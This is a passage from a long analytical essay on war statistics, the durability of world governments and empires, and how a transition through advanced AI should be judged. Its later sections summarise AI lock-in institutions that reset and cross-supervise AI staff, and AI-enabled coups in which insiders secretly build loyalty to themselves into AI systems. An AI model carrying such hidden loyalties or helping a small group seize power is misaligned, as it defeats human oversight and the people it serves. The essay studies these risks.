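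### Better doctors and typical wars

In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller argues against the idea that war is declining. He compared the deadliness of wars before and after the Second World War, using a statistical method that extreme values don't distort. He found no good evidence of a fall, whether he used total deaths, deaths per head of world population or deaths per head in the countries at war.

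*Is War Less Deadly?*, a textbook chapter about Braumoeller's work, repeats the comparison using simpler methods and newer data on interstate conflicts from 1816 to 2014. Total deaths per war showed no trend, but deaths fell relative to the world's population, the populations of the countries at war and the size of their armies. Because armies grew much more slowly than populations, the fall in deaths relative to army size means that population growth can explain only part of the decline.

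The two analyses disagree partly because the chapter compares averages of the logarithms of deaths. On a logarithmic scale, the difference between 1,000 and 10,000 deaths counts as much as the difference between 1 million and 10 million, so a few giant wars hardly affect the average. This method is good for studying typical wars, but they could become less deadly per head while the risk of a giant war stayed the same. Some researchers, including Spagat and Fagan, now think a power law isn't the best description of war sizes. If they are right, giant wars may be rarer than Clauset's model implies.

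Medicine is another likely cause. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal found that armies used to have about three wounded soldiers for every one killed, and that the best-equipped armies now have about ten. If enemy fire hits 40,000 soldiers, 10,000 of them die at the old ratio and about 3,600 at the new one. Deaths could fall by almost two thirds even with just as much fighting. If total deaths per war have not fallen, as Clauset's record indicates, while doctors save more of the wounded, the number of people injured in wars may have risen.

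### Counting pairs of states

The measured rate of war also depends on whether we count wars per year or per pair of states. If a war began every two years both in a world of 50 states and in a world of 200, the rate per pair would be 94% lower in the second, even though states had not become more peaceful. Growth in the number of states must therefore account for part of the fall of more than 90% in wars per pair that Jackson and Nei reported.

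Most pairs of states, such as Bolivia and Nepal, have almost no opportunity to fight each other. Braumoeller therefore counted only pairs that could plausibly fight, mainly neighbours and pairs that included a major power. He found no steady decline in how often such states used force against each other, although they did so less often after the Cold War ended. *Is War Less Deadly?* reports that the number of wars relative to opportunities for war has been mostly stable for 200 years. The early nineteenth century was unusually peaceful, the era of the world wars was unusually violent, and recent decades have been about average.

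A constant rate for the whole world can hide large differences between pairs of states. Okamoto, Yoshimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval*, measured 2,369 gaps between one conflict and the next in the same pair of states from 1816 to 2014. The conflicts included threats and shows of force as well as wars. Gaps of about eight months to 55 years followed a power law, with many short gaps and a few very long ones. If each pair had come into conflict at the same constant rate, long gaps would have been much rarer.

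The pattern fits the idea that two states become less likely to fight the longer they have been at peace, as seems to have happened with France and Germany. But it would also appear if some pairs had always been quarrelsome and others calm, because the quarrelsome pairs would supply most of the short gaps between conflicts. Okamoto and colleagues also measured only gaps that ended in another conflict, so their data leave out pairs that made peace for good.

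### Two thousand years of war

Two centuries contain only a few giant wars, so some researchers look further back. For *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) compiled 565 events since AD 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people. They counted civilians as well as soldiers, and included civil wars and the killings under Stalin and Mao. They then scaled each death toll to the world population of 2015, so a war that killed 1% of humanity counted as 72 million deaths.

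Their first difficulty was that the data seemed to imply an infinite average size, which is impossible because no war can kill more people than exist. They dealt with this by stretching the scale:

z = L − H × ln((H − y) / (H − L))

Here y is the scaled death toll, L is the smallest toll Cirillo and Taleb count and H is the world population of 7.2 billion. A war that killed 1% of humanity would still count as almost 1% on the new scale, one that killed half would count as 69%, and one that killed everybody would count as infinite. They could then use standard methods for extreme events, which work best without an upper limit, and convert the results back. They concluded that the true average size of a war is at least 1.5 times the recorded average, because even two thousand years is too short to include the worst wars that could happen.

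Cirillo and Taleb also found that large wars over the past 500 years occurred at random, without a trend. Ancient death tolls are often little better than guesses. For example, historians commonly say that the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China killed 13 million people, but the real number could be a tenth of that. Cirillo and Taleb therefore repeated their analysis with different death tolls and with some events left out, and the results changed little.

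Spagat and van Weezel complain that other researchers were refused access to the study's data. The study also did not test for a change at a particular date, such as 1945. If wars had become much less dangerous after the first 500 events, the remaining 65 might not have changed the overall pattern noticeably. The study is better evidence that recent averages understate the danger of war than that the danger has stayed constant.

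### A few wars cause most of the danger

Wars between states are much rarer than civil wars but tend to be deadlier. Clauset and colleagues count 191 civil wars since 1946, which averaged about 20,900 battle deaths, and 38 interstate wars, which averaged about 93,300. Interstate wars were about a sixth of these wars but caused nearly half of the battle deaths.

Clauset and colleagues studied how some wars become so large by dividing each year's estimated battle deaths in a war by the previous year's, using data from 1946 to 2008. A war with 1,000 deaths one year and 3,000 the next has an escalation factor of 3. They estimate that each further year of a war carries a 10% risk that deaths will roughly double and a 1% risk that they will grow at least tenfold. Large decreases are about as common as large increases. Because the factors multiply, several large increases in a row can turn a small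 war into a very large one.

Civil wars tend to subside once they become very intense, perhaps because rebels run short of recruits and money. Clauset and colleagues found no such tendency in interstate wars, where governments can tax, conscript and bring in allies. If this is right, a war between states remains dangerous however large it already is. But their yearly data include only 18 interstate wars that lasted more than a year. To match the sizes of interstate wars since 1823, they had to make their simulated wars start 20 times larger than civil wars and escalate twice as fast. So escalation could explain very large wars, but a different model might also explain them.

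### The record since 2003

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish research project, counts any armed conflict that involves a government and kills at least 25 people in battle in a year. It recorded 61 such conflicts in 2024, more than in any other year since 1946. Nearly all were within states, although foreign troops took part in some.

The Peace Research Institute Oslo estimated that there were about 129,000 battle deaths in 2024, or 1.6 per 100,000 people. The war between Russia and Ukraine caused about 76,000 of them, more than half. In 2022, the civil war in Ethiopia's Tigray region was deadlier, with about 100,000 battle deaths compared with about 80,000 in Ukraine.

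The war in Ukraine is large by Clauset's definition, since deaths in 2024 alone were almost three times his threshold. Other recent wars between states have been much smaller. Russia and Georgia fought for five days in 2008, and Armenia and Azerbaijan fought for six weeks in 2020, killing about 7,000 people. In 2025 India and Pakistan fought for four days, and Israel and Iran fought for twelve days, during which the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

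The war in Ukraine is the only large interstate war that began between 2004 and 2024. If large wars had kept starting every 12.8 years on average, as they did after 1940, we would have expected one or two. At the pace of 1823 to 1939, we would have expected three or four, with about a 15% chance of one or none. So although the invasion of Ukraine badly damaged the rule against conquest, it is consistent with both the long peace as Clauset measured it and Richardson's model. Two more decades of data have barely helped us tell which is right.

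### How rare the largest wars would have to become

Christiano expects the rate of war to become very low and stay there for a very long time. If wars of a certain size begin at random with an average gap of G years, the chance of having none in T years is e^(−T/G). Clauset doesn't extend his estimate over a thousand years, but the table uses this formula to do so for wars at least as deadly as the Second World War.

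| Average gap between such wars | Chance of none in 100 years | Chance of none in 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 161 years, Clauset's estimate | 54% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 years | 90% | 37% |
| 3,700 years, from Hjort's exponent after 1965 | 97% | 76% |
| 9,500 years | 99% | 90% |

In Clauset's own simulations, the chance of no such war in a century is 57%, slightly higher than this formula gives. To have a 90% chance of avoiding such a war for a thousand years, humanity would need to make them about 60 times rarer than Clauset estimates. Gradual progress may come too late. If the rate of such wars started at his estimate and halved every century, the chance of never having another would be only about 29%, because most of the risk would come in the first two centuries.

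Such a large fall could already have happened. At Clauset's rate, the world had a 61% chance of getting through the 80 years from 1946 to 2025 without a war as deadly as the Second World War. At one such war per 9,500 years, the chance was 99%. Going 80 years without one is therefore only about 1.6 times as likely at the lower rate. Someone who in 1945 gave the lower rate a 10% chance of being right should now give it about 15%. It would take about 490 years without such a war for the evidence to favour the lower rate by a factor of 20.

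## Whether a world government would last and what it would risk

A world government would end wars between states only while it lasted. If it broke up, the states that replaced it could fight each other again. So for Christiano's forecast to hold in the very long run, states would have to stay united or keep reuniting.

Suppose that in each year of division there is a chance f that the world unites, and in each year of unity a chance d that it breaks up. Every union but the last must end in a break-up, so over a long time the two happen equally often. The world then spends a share of its time united equal to

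f / (f + d)

If, for example, a world government formed once per 1,000 years of division and lasted 300 years on average, the world would be united for 300 of every 1,300 years, or about 23% of the time. A prediction made during a period of division that a world government would arise within 5,000 years would have a 99% chance of being right, even though states would be separate for more than three quarters of history. For the world to be united 90% of the time, governments would have to last 9,000 years on average, or the gaps between them would have to average about 33 years.

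The model holds the two chances constant, but people who had lived through a collapse might rebuild quickly because they missed the old order, or might refuse to try again.

### How long empires have lasted

The closest evidence on how long a world government might last comes from large empires. Taagepera measured how long each large polity stayed above half of its greatest stable area. For the 78 that had ended, the median was 130 years, and only 16 lasted 300 years or more. The Parthian and Sassanid empires of Iran, which he counts as one, lasted 700 years. He found no trend in duration over five thousand years, so large polities apparently did not become longer-lasting as rulers learned to govern larger areas.

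Taagepera and Nemčok (2024), in *Empires*, list 98 major empires. Another chapter of their book, *Growth–Decline Patterns and Durations of Empires*, puts the usual duration at 180 years for the largest empires and 100 when lesser ones are included. It suggests that once an empire stops growing, more of its people coordinate the work of others and fewer produce anything, until it collapses even if nothing else is wrong with it. A government of the whole Earth would have no territory left to grow into, so it might decline in the same way.

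Arbesman (2011) studied 41 empires from 3000 BC to AD 600 and found an average life of about 220 years. Their lifetimes fit an exponential distribution, which means an old empire was about as likely to fall in the next year as a young one. At that rate, about 1% of empires would last a thousand years.

The ancient entries in such lists are sometimes doubtful. Book and Sword's *Be Careful with Rein Taagepera’s Lists of Largest Empires* (2020) cites an entry giving the Medes of ancient Iran 2.8 million square kilometres, though many historians doubt that the Medes ever had an empire of that kind. Taagepera's measure is also a generous test of whether a world government would last, because it still counts an empire as lasting after it has lost 40% of its land, when a world government with such losses would no longer be a world government.

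But outsiders destroyed many of these empires. Spain conquered the Aztecs and the Inca, and the Mongols conquered Song China. Nobody could conquer a world government from outside, at least while humans lived only on Earth. If outsiders caused half of all collapses, removing the threat of outside conquest would double the average life from 220 years to 440. The table shows how much this would matter at two invented rates of formation.

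| Average life of a world government | Share of time united, if one forms per 1,000 years of division | Share of time united, if one forms per 4,000 years of division |
|---|---|---|
| 220 years | 18% | 5% |
| 440 years | 31% | 10% |
| 9,000 years | 90% | 69% |
| 1,000,000 years | 99.9% | 99.6% |

Empires also broke up from within. The Islamic Caliphate covered 11.1 million square kilometres in 750. Cordoba seceded in 756 and North Africa by 800. By 900 the caliphs controlled only about a million square kilometres, although they still nominally ruled a much larger area.

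### Why China kept reuniting

China is the best example of a large region that broke apart and reunited many times. Ko, Koyama and Sng (2018) report in *Unified China and Divided Europe* that one authority ruled the land between the Mongolian steppe and the South China Sea for 1,008 of the years between AD 0 and 1800. They also found China united in 59% of the decades from 220 BC to 1839. In the model, this means the average period of unity was about 1.4 times as long as the average period of division.

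Western Europe is almost as large as the part of China studied, but no one reunited it for long after the fall of Rome. Europe had 37 states in AD 600 and 114 by 1300. So two regions of similar size and roughly similar technology spent very different shares of their history united.

Ko and his colleagues think China tended to unite and Europe to stay divided mainly because their threats came from different directions. China's worst enemies were nomads who attacked from the steppe to the north, and small states lacked the resources to hold them off alone. Europe faced Vikings, Magyars and Muslim armies on different sides, and a distant emperor could not protect everyone at once. Each additional nomadic attack in a decade was associated with a slightly lower chance that China was united in that decade, probably because attacks could bring down a dynasty. In the long run, each additional attack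 was associated with a 6 to 8 percentage point higher chance that China was united.

China suffered about 2.5 such attacks per decade on average. Taken at face value, the estimates imply that without any attacks, China would have been united only about 40% of the time. This is a large extrapolation, and other causes may explain the link between attacks and unity. Ko and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the attacks by using droughts and floods, since drought often drove nomads to raid. They found an even larger effect, but they warn that the weather could have affected China's unity in other ways.

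Writing may have helped too. Taagepera and Nemčok's book *More People, Fewer States* (2024) argues that Chinese characters held together people who spoke different languages, whereas alphabets tended to divide them. Chinese rulers who reunited the country could also claim to be restoring an earlier union. The founders of a first world government would have no steppe nomads to fear, no common script and no earlier union to restore. If it broke up, later founders could claim to be restoring it.

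### Life without foreign enemies

A lack of enemies could protect a world government from conquest and also help it survive in other ways. Rebels against it could get help only from other rebels, whereas the American rebels against Britain gained France as an ally in 1778 and later received a French army and fleet. Citizens of a world government also couldn't compare their lives with those of people in a better-run country.

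Deudney is more hopeful, according to *The Resurgent Idea of World Government*. He thinks a world government could stay small and federal because it would have no foreign threats to justify heavy taxes and conscription. But low taxes and few soldiers would make it harder to stop a large province from leaving.

According to Bostrom, a world government would also lose the pressure and examples that rival states provide. If a state adopts a ruinous economic system today, more successful states may overtake it, or its people may copy their methods. A badly run world government could decline for much longer before anyone had a working alternative to copy. It might reduce this danger by keeping many different societies within its borders, but it would have to be fairly well run to adopt such a policy.

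A world government would have no outside enemies, which would remove a common cause of collapse but also a common reason for staying together. China's history gives some reason to think that outside enemies do a lot to hold a state together.

### War inside one government

If a province tried to leave a world government, the government would have to let it go or fight. The same armies that would once have fought a war between countries could then fight a civil war. When the American Civil War began in 1861, the states' own militias supplied many of the first soldiers on both sides.

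A world government might make some causes of war worse. Whoever controlled it would control everyone, so there would be more to fight over. There would also be no outsiders to keep the peace after a civil war. Today, peacekeepers from other countries seem to reduce the risk of renewed civil war considerably. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it left nuclear weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. The last three had handed theirs over by the end of 1996, partly because of American money and pressure. If a world government broke up, no outside power could pay its provinces to disarm.

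Since 1946 the average civil war has killed less than a quarter as many people in battle as the average interstate war. But most of those civil wars took place in small or medium-sized countries, so they are weak evidence about what would happen if a government over billions of people collapsed. Imperial China is a closer comparison. Ko and colleagues count five wars in China before 1750 with estimated death tolls above 5 million, and only two in Europe. European states fought each other more often, but the worst Chinese wars involved the collapse, or near collapse, of a whole empire.

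Most of the victims died of disease and hunger. The figures are highly speculative, as Ko and colleagues say. The wars they single out were not purely civil wars, because nomads or people of nomadic origin played a part in them. The Taiping Rebellion of 1850 to 1864, however, began inside China, and historians commonly estimate that at least 20 million people died in it.

If each collapse of a world government killed 5% of humanity, the one collapse every 1,300 years in the first illustration would average about 3.8 deaths per 100,000 people per year. That is more than twice the rate of battle deaths in 2024, although the 3.8 also includes deaths from famine and disease. So a world that was peaceful between collapses could still lose more people to war in the long run than the present one does.

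A political union can break up peacefully, as Czechoslovakia did when it split into two states in 1993. The Soviet Union's end was mostly peaceful in Russia and Ukraine at the time, but wars in Tajikistan, Chechnya and elsewhere in the Caucasus killed tens of thousands of people within a few years.

### Goals that machines could keep

All these empires depended on people, who die, change their minds and sometimes disobey orders. The most detailed argument that AI could remove these weaknesses is Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), which Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman wrote in 2022. By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They think that if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up an institution run by such systems and let it defend itself, it could last for at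 least millions of years, and perhaps trillions, while pursuing almost any goal its founders chose. They claim that this is feasible, but not that it is likely.

The institution would first need to preserve an understanding of its goal. The people who wrote an old constitution can't tell us what they would have thought about a new problem. An institution with AGI could store an artificial mind that understood the goal in detail and consult a fresh copy whenever a hard question came up.

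Computers can protect such a mind by comparing several copies and keeping whatever most of them agree on. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of getting a particular bit wrong between checks. With three copies, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time. With eleven, it is wrong less than once in two billion checks. This works only if the errors are independent, so the institution would keep the copies far enough apart that no single earthquake could destroy them all.

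A lasting world government would also need loyal staff, including any AI systems it used. AI systems that act in the world have to learn, and learning might change their goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest often resetting them to a tested state and having recently reset copies supervise those that have run longer. For important decisions, several copies could consider the arguments in different orders and compare their conclusions. A very cautious institution could forbid any line of thought that destabilized its AI systems, or stop philosophical and technological progress altogether.

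Finally, the institution would have to watch people closely enough to stop them from building a rival power, making weapons of mass destruction, or settling space beyond its reach. It could do this if its loyal AI systems far outnumbered its opponents' people and machines.

Much depends on whether anyone can make AI systems reliably pursue the intended goals, a problem researchers have not solved. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution would face an easier version of it, because human-level systems would be enough and the institution could ban more efficient but less trustworthy ones. They consider the arguments about storage and defence solid, and the one about loyalty less certain. Leaving aside the chance of meeting aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

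Loyalty looks much harder to guarantee than memory. Hardware faults can affect each copy separately, but copies of one mind have the same blind spots, so an argument that misleads one may mislead them all. Giving them different experiences would make their mistakes more independent, but also give them more ways to disagree about what the goal meant.

Later writers have mostly taken up the argument rather than refuted it. Assadi treats stable AI systems as one way humanity might choose its future, provided that some humans actually chose the systems' goals. He credits Finnveden with the point that competition could begin again whenever civilisations from two planets met. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argued that such institutions are one way people might settle much of the long-run future fairly soon.

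If Finnveden and colleagues are right, the chance of collapse could fall almost to zero, and a permanent union would then eventually form even if unions were very rare. They argue more generally that a society with a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state will enter one sooner or later. But division could also be permanent, as in one of their examples, where separate groups settle space in different directions and can never again coordinate. If permanent unity had a 1% chance of starting each century and permanent division a 2% chance, the world would end up united only one time in three.

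Assadi points out that even a world government that lasted a million years before breaking into rival states would have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the time that Earth can support life. If that time is a billion years, the fraction is 0.1%. This matters a great deal for whether competition will shape most of the future, but less for a forecast about war, since hardly anyone would say Christiano was wrong if war disappeared for a million years.

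### A government nobody could leave

People might resist a world government because they feared it would last. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that totalitarian governments have had trouble surviving partly because their leaders die and their successors want something different, and partly because freer countries exist. He thought that members of the Soviet Communist Party had lost faith in their system because they saw that people abroad were richer and happier. A world government would have no freer neighbours, and new technology might keep its leaders alive or help them choose obedient successors.

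Caplan thought that having separate countries greatly reduced the danger of lasting global totalitarianism. He guessed that there was a 5% chance of a totalitarian world government emerging within a thousand years and lasting for at least another thousand. He lowered this to 0.1% if the number of countries did not fall, and raised it to 25% if the number fell to one.

The death of leaders may matter less than he believed. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would rule only about four years longer if people did not age. Most dictators apparently lose power in other ways, such as coups, though an army of loyal machines might prevent those too.

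Hanson worries about a gentler kind of world government that might arise without anyone founding it. He argues that national elites are merging into a single global elite that could gradually come to govern. As an example of converging policies, Assadi cites the similar rules on human cloning in very different countries. If people in power everywhere want each other's approval, they may reject the same unusual ideas, and nobody will find out whether those ideas work. If each of 200 countries independently has a 2% chance of trying a strange but useful policy, the chance that at least one tries it is about 98%, compared with 2% if one elite decides for all of them.

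The same elite could also stop experiments that endangered everyone, such as work on a deadly virus, where one reckless country could cause a disaster. Hanson's elite might have no force to impose its views, in which case it would not be a strong world government. The United States and China disagree about enough to suggest that such an elite is far from established.

The concern that people could not escape a world dictatorship seems harder to dismiss, because there would be no other country to go to. By contrast, about three million people left East Germany before its government built the Berlin Wall in 1961. In September 1989 Hungary let East Germans cross its border into Austria, and tens of thousands left. The Wall opened two months later.

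### Whether a safe union would also be a weak one

Supporters of world government reply that it need not put all power in one place. The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, in *Global Democracy* (2008), argues for a world government under a parliament that people everywhere elect. The political theorist Luis Cabrera, in *Political Theory of Global Justice* (2004), defends a democratic world state and treats the European Union as an early example of how states might integrate. In a federal version, provinces could keep control of schools, policing and most taxes, and courts could overrule the central government when it exceeded its powers.

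A federation could also let people move between provinces. About six million Black Americans left the South between 1910 and 1970, many of them to escape its racial laws. But moving away only works as an escape if the central government allows it. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required officials in free states to help return people who had escaped from slavery. Many of those people therefore went on to Canada, where American law could not reach them.

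Courts and elections may not restrain a ruler who controls all the soldiers. Provinces with their own forces could resist such a ruler, but they could also secede or attack each other. Suppose a loose federation would last 300 years on average and a tightly controlled one 3,000. If either forms once per 1,000 years of division, the world would be united 23% of the time in the first case and 75% in the second. The tightly controlled union would better fulfil a forecast of lasting unity, but people could also have more reason to fear it.

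Making a world government last conflicts only partly with limiting its power. Switzerland's constitution of 1848 forbade the cantons to make political alliances with one another but left them many of their other powers. The country has not had a civil war since, though its powerful neighbours have always given the cantons a reason to stay together. A world federation could likewise take away its members' armies and still divide control of the one that remained, for example by requiring several regions to approve its use. It could also let members leave lawfully. This would make a break-up easier, but a peaceful break-up would do far less harm than a war to prevent one.

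AI could in principle enforce such an arrangement. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution might resist every change except those from approved sources, such as democratic votes. It could then protect elections and the right to leave. But machines would also replace the soldiers whose disobedience has sometimes saved people from their rulers. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power and sent troops to Moscow, but their planned attack on the Russian parliament never happened, partly because some commanders refused to carry it out. If the founders of a world government gave the wrong people the power to change its rules, obedient machines would enforce that mistake too.

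## How a transition through advanced AI should be judged

Founders are more likely to give the wrong people power if they must decide in a hurry, and advanced AI could leave them very little time. In his 2023 interview with Patel, Christiano hoped that AI would bring peace sooner, but he expected people to build the technology within years unless they agreed to go slower. He thought humans would naturally want several generations to decide whether to hand the world over to machines, so he said he would like to "decouple" the social change from the technological one.

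### Building AI without settling everything else

Under decoupling, humans would go on competing, but AI systems would do more and more of the work, including fighting any wars. Someone might put her savings into an index fund while AI systems ran the companies in it. Christiano thinks this may be the best world people can reach, though he doesn't call it the best imaginable. Nobody would have to reform how the world is governed or choose humanity's successors before AI systems started work. People would go on talking, raising children and living with the technology, and each generation could try to decide a little better than the last.

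Christiano added that people could postpone the larger questions if they could build AI that they were happy to trust with a company or a war. If they could cope with an AI system only by handing the world over to it, he said, they shouldn't build it. At the time, he sat on the trust that was to choose most of the board of Anthropic, an AI company, and he said he would be unhappy if Anthropic decided by itself that humanity was ready for a handover. He didn't want to make that decision himself either. He thought even a hundred years was probably too soon to replace humans with machines.

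Christiano doesn't offer a checklist, but his remarks suggest four tests for any transition:

- Catastrophe: how likely is the transition to kill a large share of humanity or permanently take control away from humans?
- Openness: could people still change course afterwards?
- Participation: how many groups and countries would have a real say?
- Endurance: would life be tolerable if rivalry lasted for generations?

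Political unity isn't one of the four tests. A conqueror could unite the world and still fail on openness and participation, and a world of separate states could pass all four.

The value of keeping choices open depends on the dangers of waiting. Suppose people have a 60% chance of choosing well if they decide now and an 80% chance if they wait a generation. If waiting carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, their chance of a good result is 72%, so they should wait. If the risk is 30%, that chance falls to 56%, and they would do better to decide now.

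Participation can also conflict with safety. Patel pointed out that people wouldn't want everyone to have AI that could design a biological weapon, but they also wouldn't want only one group to have advanced AI. Christiano answered that the law might restrict particular dangers and leave most other uses alone. It might stop even a very rich person from owning a factory that could make tanks, or from asking an AI system how to kill a million people. He found persuasion harder to restrict, because the line between ordinary argument and manipulation is unclear.

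### A thousand years in a month

If AI could speed up social change as much as technological change, there would be less need to decouple them. Patel summed up the view of Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, as a thousand years of intellectual or social progress happening in about a month. Christiano described his own view as less extreme.

In *Carl Shulman*, the transcript of a 2023 interview, Shulman explains why AI research might accelerate greatly. Over one period, the number of computations a dollar could buy rose about a million-fold, while the labour needed rose only 18-fold. Each doubling of labour therefore brought four to five doublings of computing power per dollar. If AI systems did the research, each doubling of computing power would also double the research workforce.

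On these figures, each doubling needs about 16% more work than the last but has twice as many researchers to do it, so it takes about 58% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took a year, the next would take seven months and the one after that four. At that rate, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than two and a half years, which is impossible. Shulman expects physical limits to stop the process eventually, and a shortage of some other input could slow it sooner.

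In *Carl Shulman on government and society after AGI*, an interview with Rob Wiblin, Shulman describes how AI might bring social progress as well as better computers. If tests could show that some AI advisers had better judgement than any human, people with opposing politics could consult them and get the same answer. An official who ignored their advice would then look negligent. Shulman thinks such advisers would have told officials in Wuhan to report the first unexplained illnesses of the COVID-19 pandemic, and that ignoring the advice would have ended an official's career.

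Two hostile governments could use the same AI adviser to estimate who would win a war. They would then have less to disagree about, provided that both trusted the adviser and gave it their military secrets, which governments close to war would probably be reluctant to do.

Shulman also describes how advisers could make people's judgement worse. A ruling party could train AI to strengthen loyalty and then use it on its own officials, until the leaders believed their own propaganda. He notes that Mikhail Gorbachev rose to the top of the Soviet Union while thinking much of its system was terrible. A party with a reliable test of loyalty might never have promoted him.

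Some social progress also takes time no matter how fast anyone thinks. France and Germany came to trust each other partly because each saw the other keep its promises for decades. If a tenth of the time needed to learn to avoid war is waiting of this kind, progress that would have taken 1,000 years would still take 100, even if AI did the rest instantly.

MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider a milder acceleration in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), in which a century of technological progress takes a decade or less. If political crises also sped up tenfold, the 13 days of the Cuban missile crisis would shrink to 31 hours, but leaders would need as much sleep as before. AI would probably shorten the time people need to reform their institutions, but it would shorten the time available even more, so Christiano is right to doubt that the two changes will finish together.

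### Decisions that can't wait

People can't postpone every social decision, because some are part of building the technology. If AI systems fight wars, someone has to decide whose orders they obey. Shulman says that in a world with thousands or millions of robots per person, keeping AI out of the armed forces would be close to disarming. But Wiblin points out that if every machine obeyed the same general, the country would be extremely unstable.

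Shulman wants military AI systems to refuse to take part in a coup, and he wants outsiders to be able to verify this. Changing the systems' rules should require broad support, such as a supermajority that includes several political parties. He also suggests faster courts, and perhaps more frequent elections while technology changes quickly. A country would need to settle these constitutional questions before it automated its army.

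*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways a few people could use advanced AI to seize power. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems openly loyal to him. Someone at an AI company could secretly build loyalty to himself into systems that the government later uses. A small group could keep the most powerful AI for itself and use it to plan a takeover. In each case the plotters would need far fewer human helpers than past plotters did, so fewer people could stop them by refusing to help.

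If such a group took over the country that led in AI, it might try to dominate the rest of the world. Christiano's requirement that no single company decide for humanity therefore needs to cover governments too. A transition could leave two hundred states in place and still fail on participation if one person commanded the strongest state's machines.

People may also be unable to postpone the question of AI's moral status. Christiano told Patel there was a significant chance that people would eventually build AI systems that it would be seriously wrong to mistreat. If people used such systems as tools while they spent generations deliberating, they would be committing a great injustice during that time. Christiano thinks people in that situation shouldn't build large numbers of AI systems for profit.

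His rule against building AI that forces a handover also needs someone to enforce it. A company that refused to build such AI while its rivals went ahead would only fall behind. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, wrote that he could hardly imagine humanity keeping control of AI a thousand times smarter than humans, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He also wrote that people shouldn't accept a handover. If Wang is right on both points, humanity would need an agreement not to build such systems. This agreement could be much narrower than a world government, but it would have to be in place before the technology exists.

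### When a rival seems about to pull ahead

States would need time to negotiate that agreement, and AI might give some of them a reason to fight before they reach it, because a sudden shift in power can lead a declining state to attack. Suppose AI raises one side's chance of victory by 40 percentage points. Spread over 20 years, that is only two points a year, but if it happens in a single year, it is well above the 25-point jump that can be enough to cause a war in Powell's model.

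The declining state must also believe that the shift is coming and that force could stop it. Suppose B will lose 60 if A's AI project succeeds. An attack on A's data centres would have an even chance of stopping the project, but B would lose 15 in the resulting war. If B thinks the project has a 30% chance of success, the attack saves it 9 on average and isn't worthwhile. If B is certain that the project will succeed, the attack saves it 30 on average, twice what it would lose in the war.

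Clear evidence that AI was about to become decisive could therefore be dangerous, because it would make a preventive attack more attractive to whichever state was behind. Shulman expects the same evidence to make governments much more willing to control AI, which seems right.

*Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* (Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak, 2025) is fairly reassuring. History gives this view some support. American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but the United States didn't attack, and China tested a bomb in October 1964. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, when Iraq had little ability to hit back. No state has clearly started a war against a nuclear power to stop it from growing stronger. AI might change this if a state feared it would soon lose its own nuclear deterrent.

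Some writers want to use the fear of preventive attack to keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argue that states can deter one another from trying to dominate the world with AI. Any state that tried would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, at first by hacking and if necessary by bombing data centres.

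A policy of sabotage could discourage an obvious race for supremacy, but states would have to agree on what counted as one. Under nuclear deterrence, states threaten to respond to an attack, which is usually easy to recognise. Under a policy of sabotage, a government would have to respond to research, which it might misunderstand or discover too late. The same data centre could be used to train a medical system or a military one. The policy would also give every state a reason to hide its work, which would make inspection harder.

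### What a large lead could do

If nobody stopped the leader, it might be able to unite the world without a battle. Suppose the leader, A, has a 98% chance of winning a war against B over a prize worth 100, and the war would cost A 1 and B 15. B can expect 2 minus 15, or −13, from fighting, so B does better to give in even if A demands everything, including B's independence. The rate of war could then fall to almost zero for the reason Christiano gives, that war is costly, but only A would have any say in what happened next.

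Even a short lead could become this large if economies grew much faster. A country one year ahead of another is about 3.5% richer if both double their output every 20 years, twice as rich if they double it every year, and 16 times as rich if they double it every three months. In *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* (2025), Davidson argued that a leader in AI might come to produce more than all other countries combined without attacking anyone. Other countries could still catch up by buying, copying or stealing the technology.

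A leader may also decide not to use its advantage. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, but it did not try to conquer the Soviet Union. Its advantage was smaller than it looks, since it had only about 50 bombs in 1948 and the Soviet army was in the middle of Europe. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority over atomic energy but wanted to keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed. The leader's restraint was not enough to create a common authority, because neither side would take the first risk.

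### Bostrom's case for governing early

Bostrom gives a different reason why a patient transition could fail. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls do both good and harm, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys any civilisation that invents it. Humanity has drawn many white balls, some grey ones and no black ones so far, but it cannot undo an invention.

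His hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, people will at some point gain capabilities that are extremely likely to devastate civilisation unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". By this he means a world where states can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, no authority can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so much that some would misuse almost anything.

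Suppose anyone could make a nuclear bomb in a kitchen and one adult in a million wanted to use one. Six billion adults would include 6,000 would-be attackers, and police who stopped 99.9% of them would still miss six. Bostrom considers responding to this kind of danger with extremely effective policing, which might require constant surveillance of everyone.

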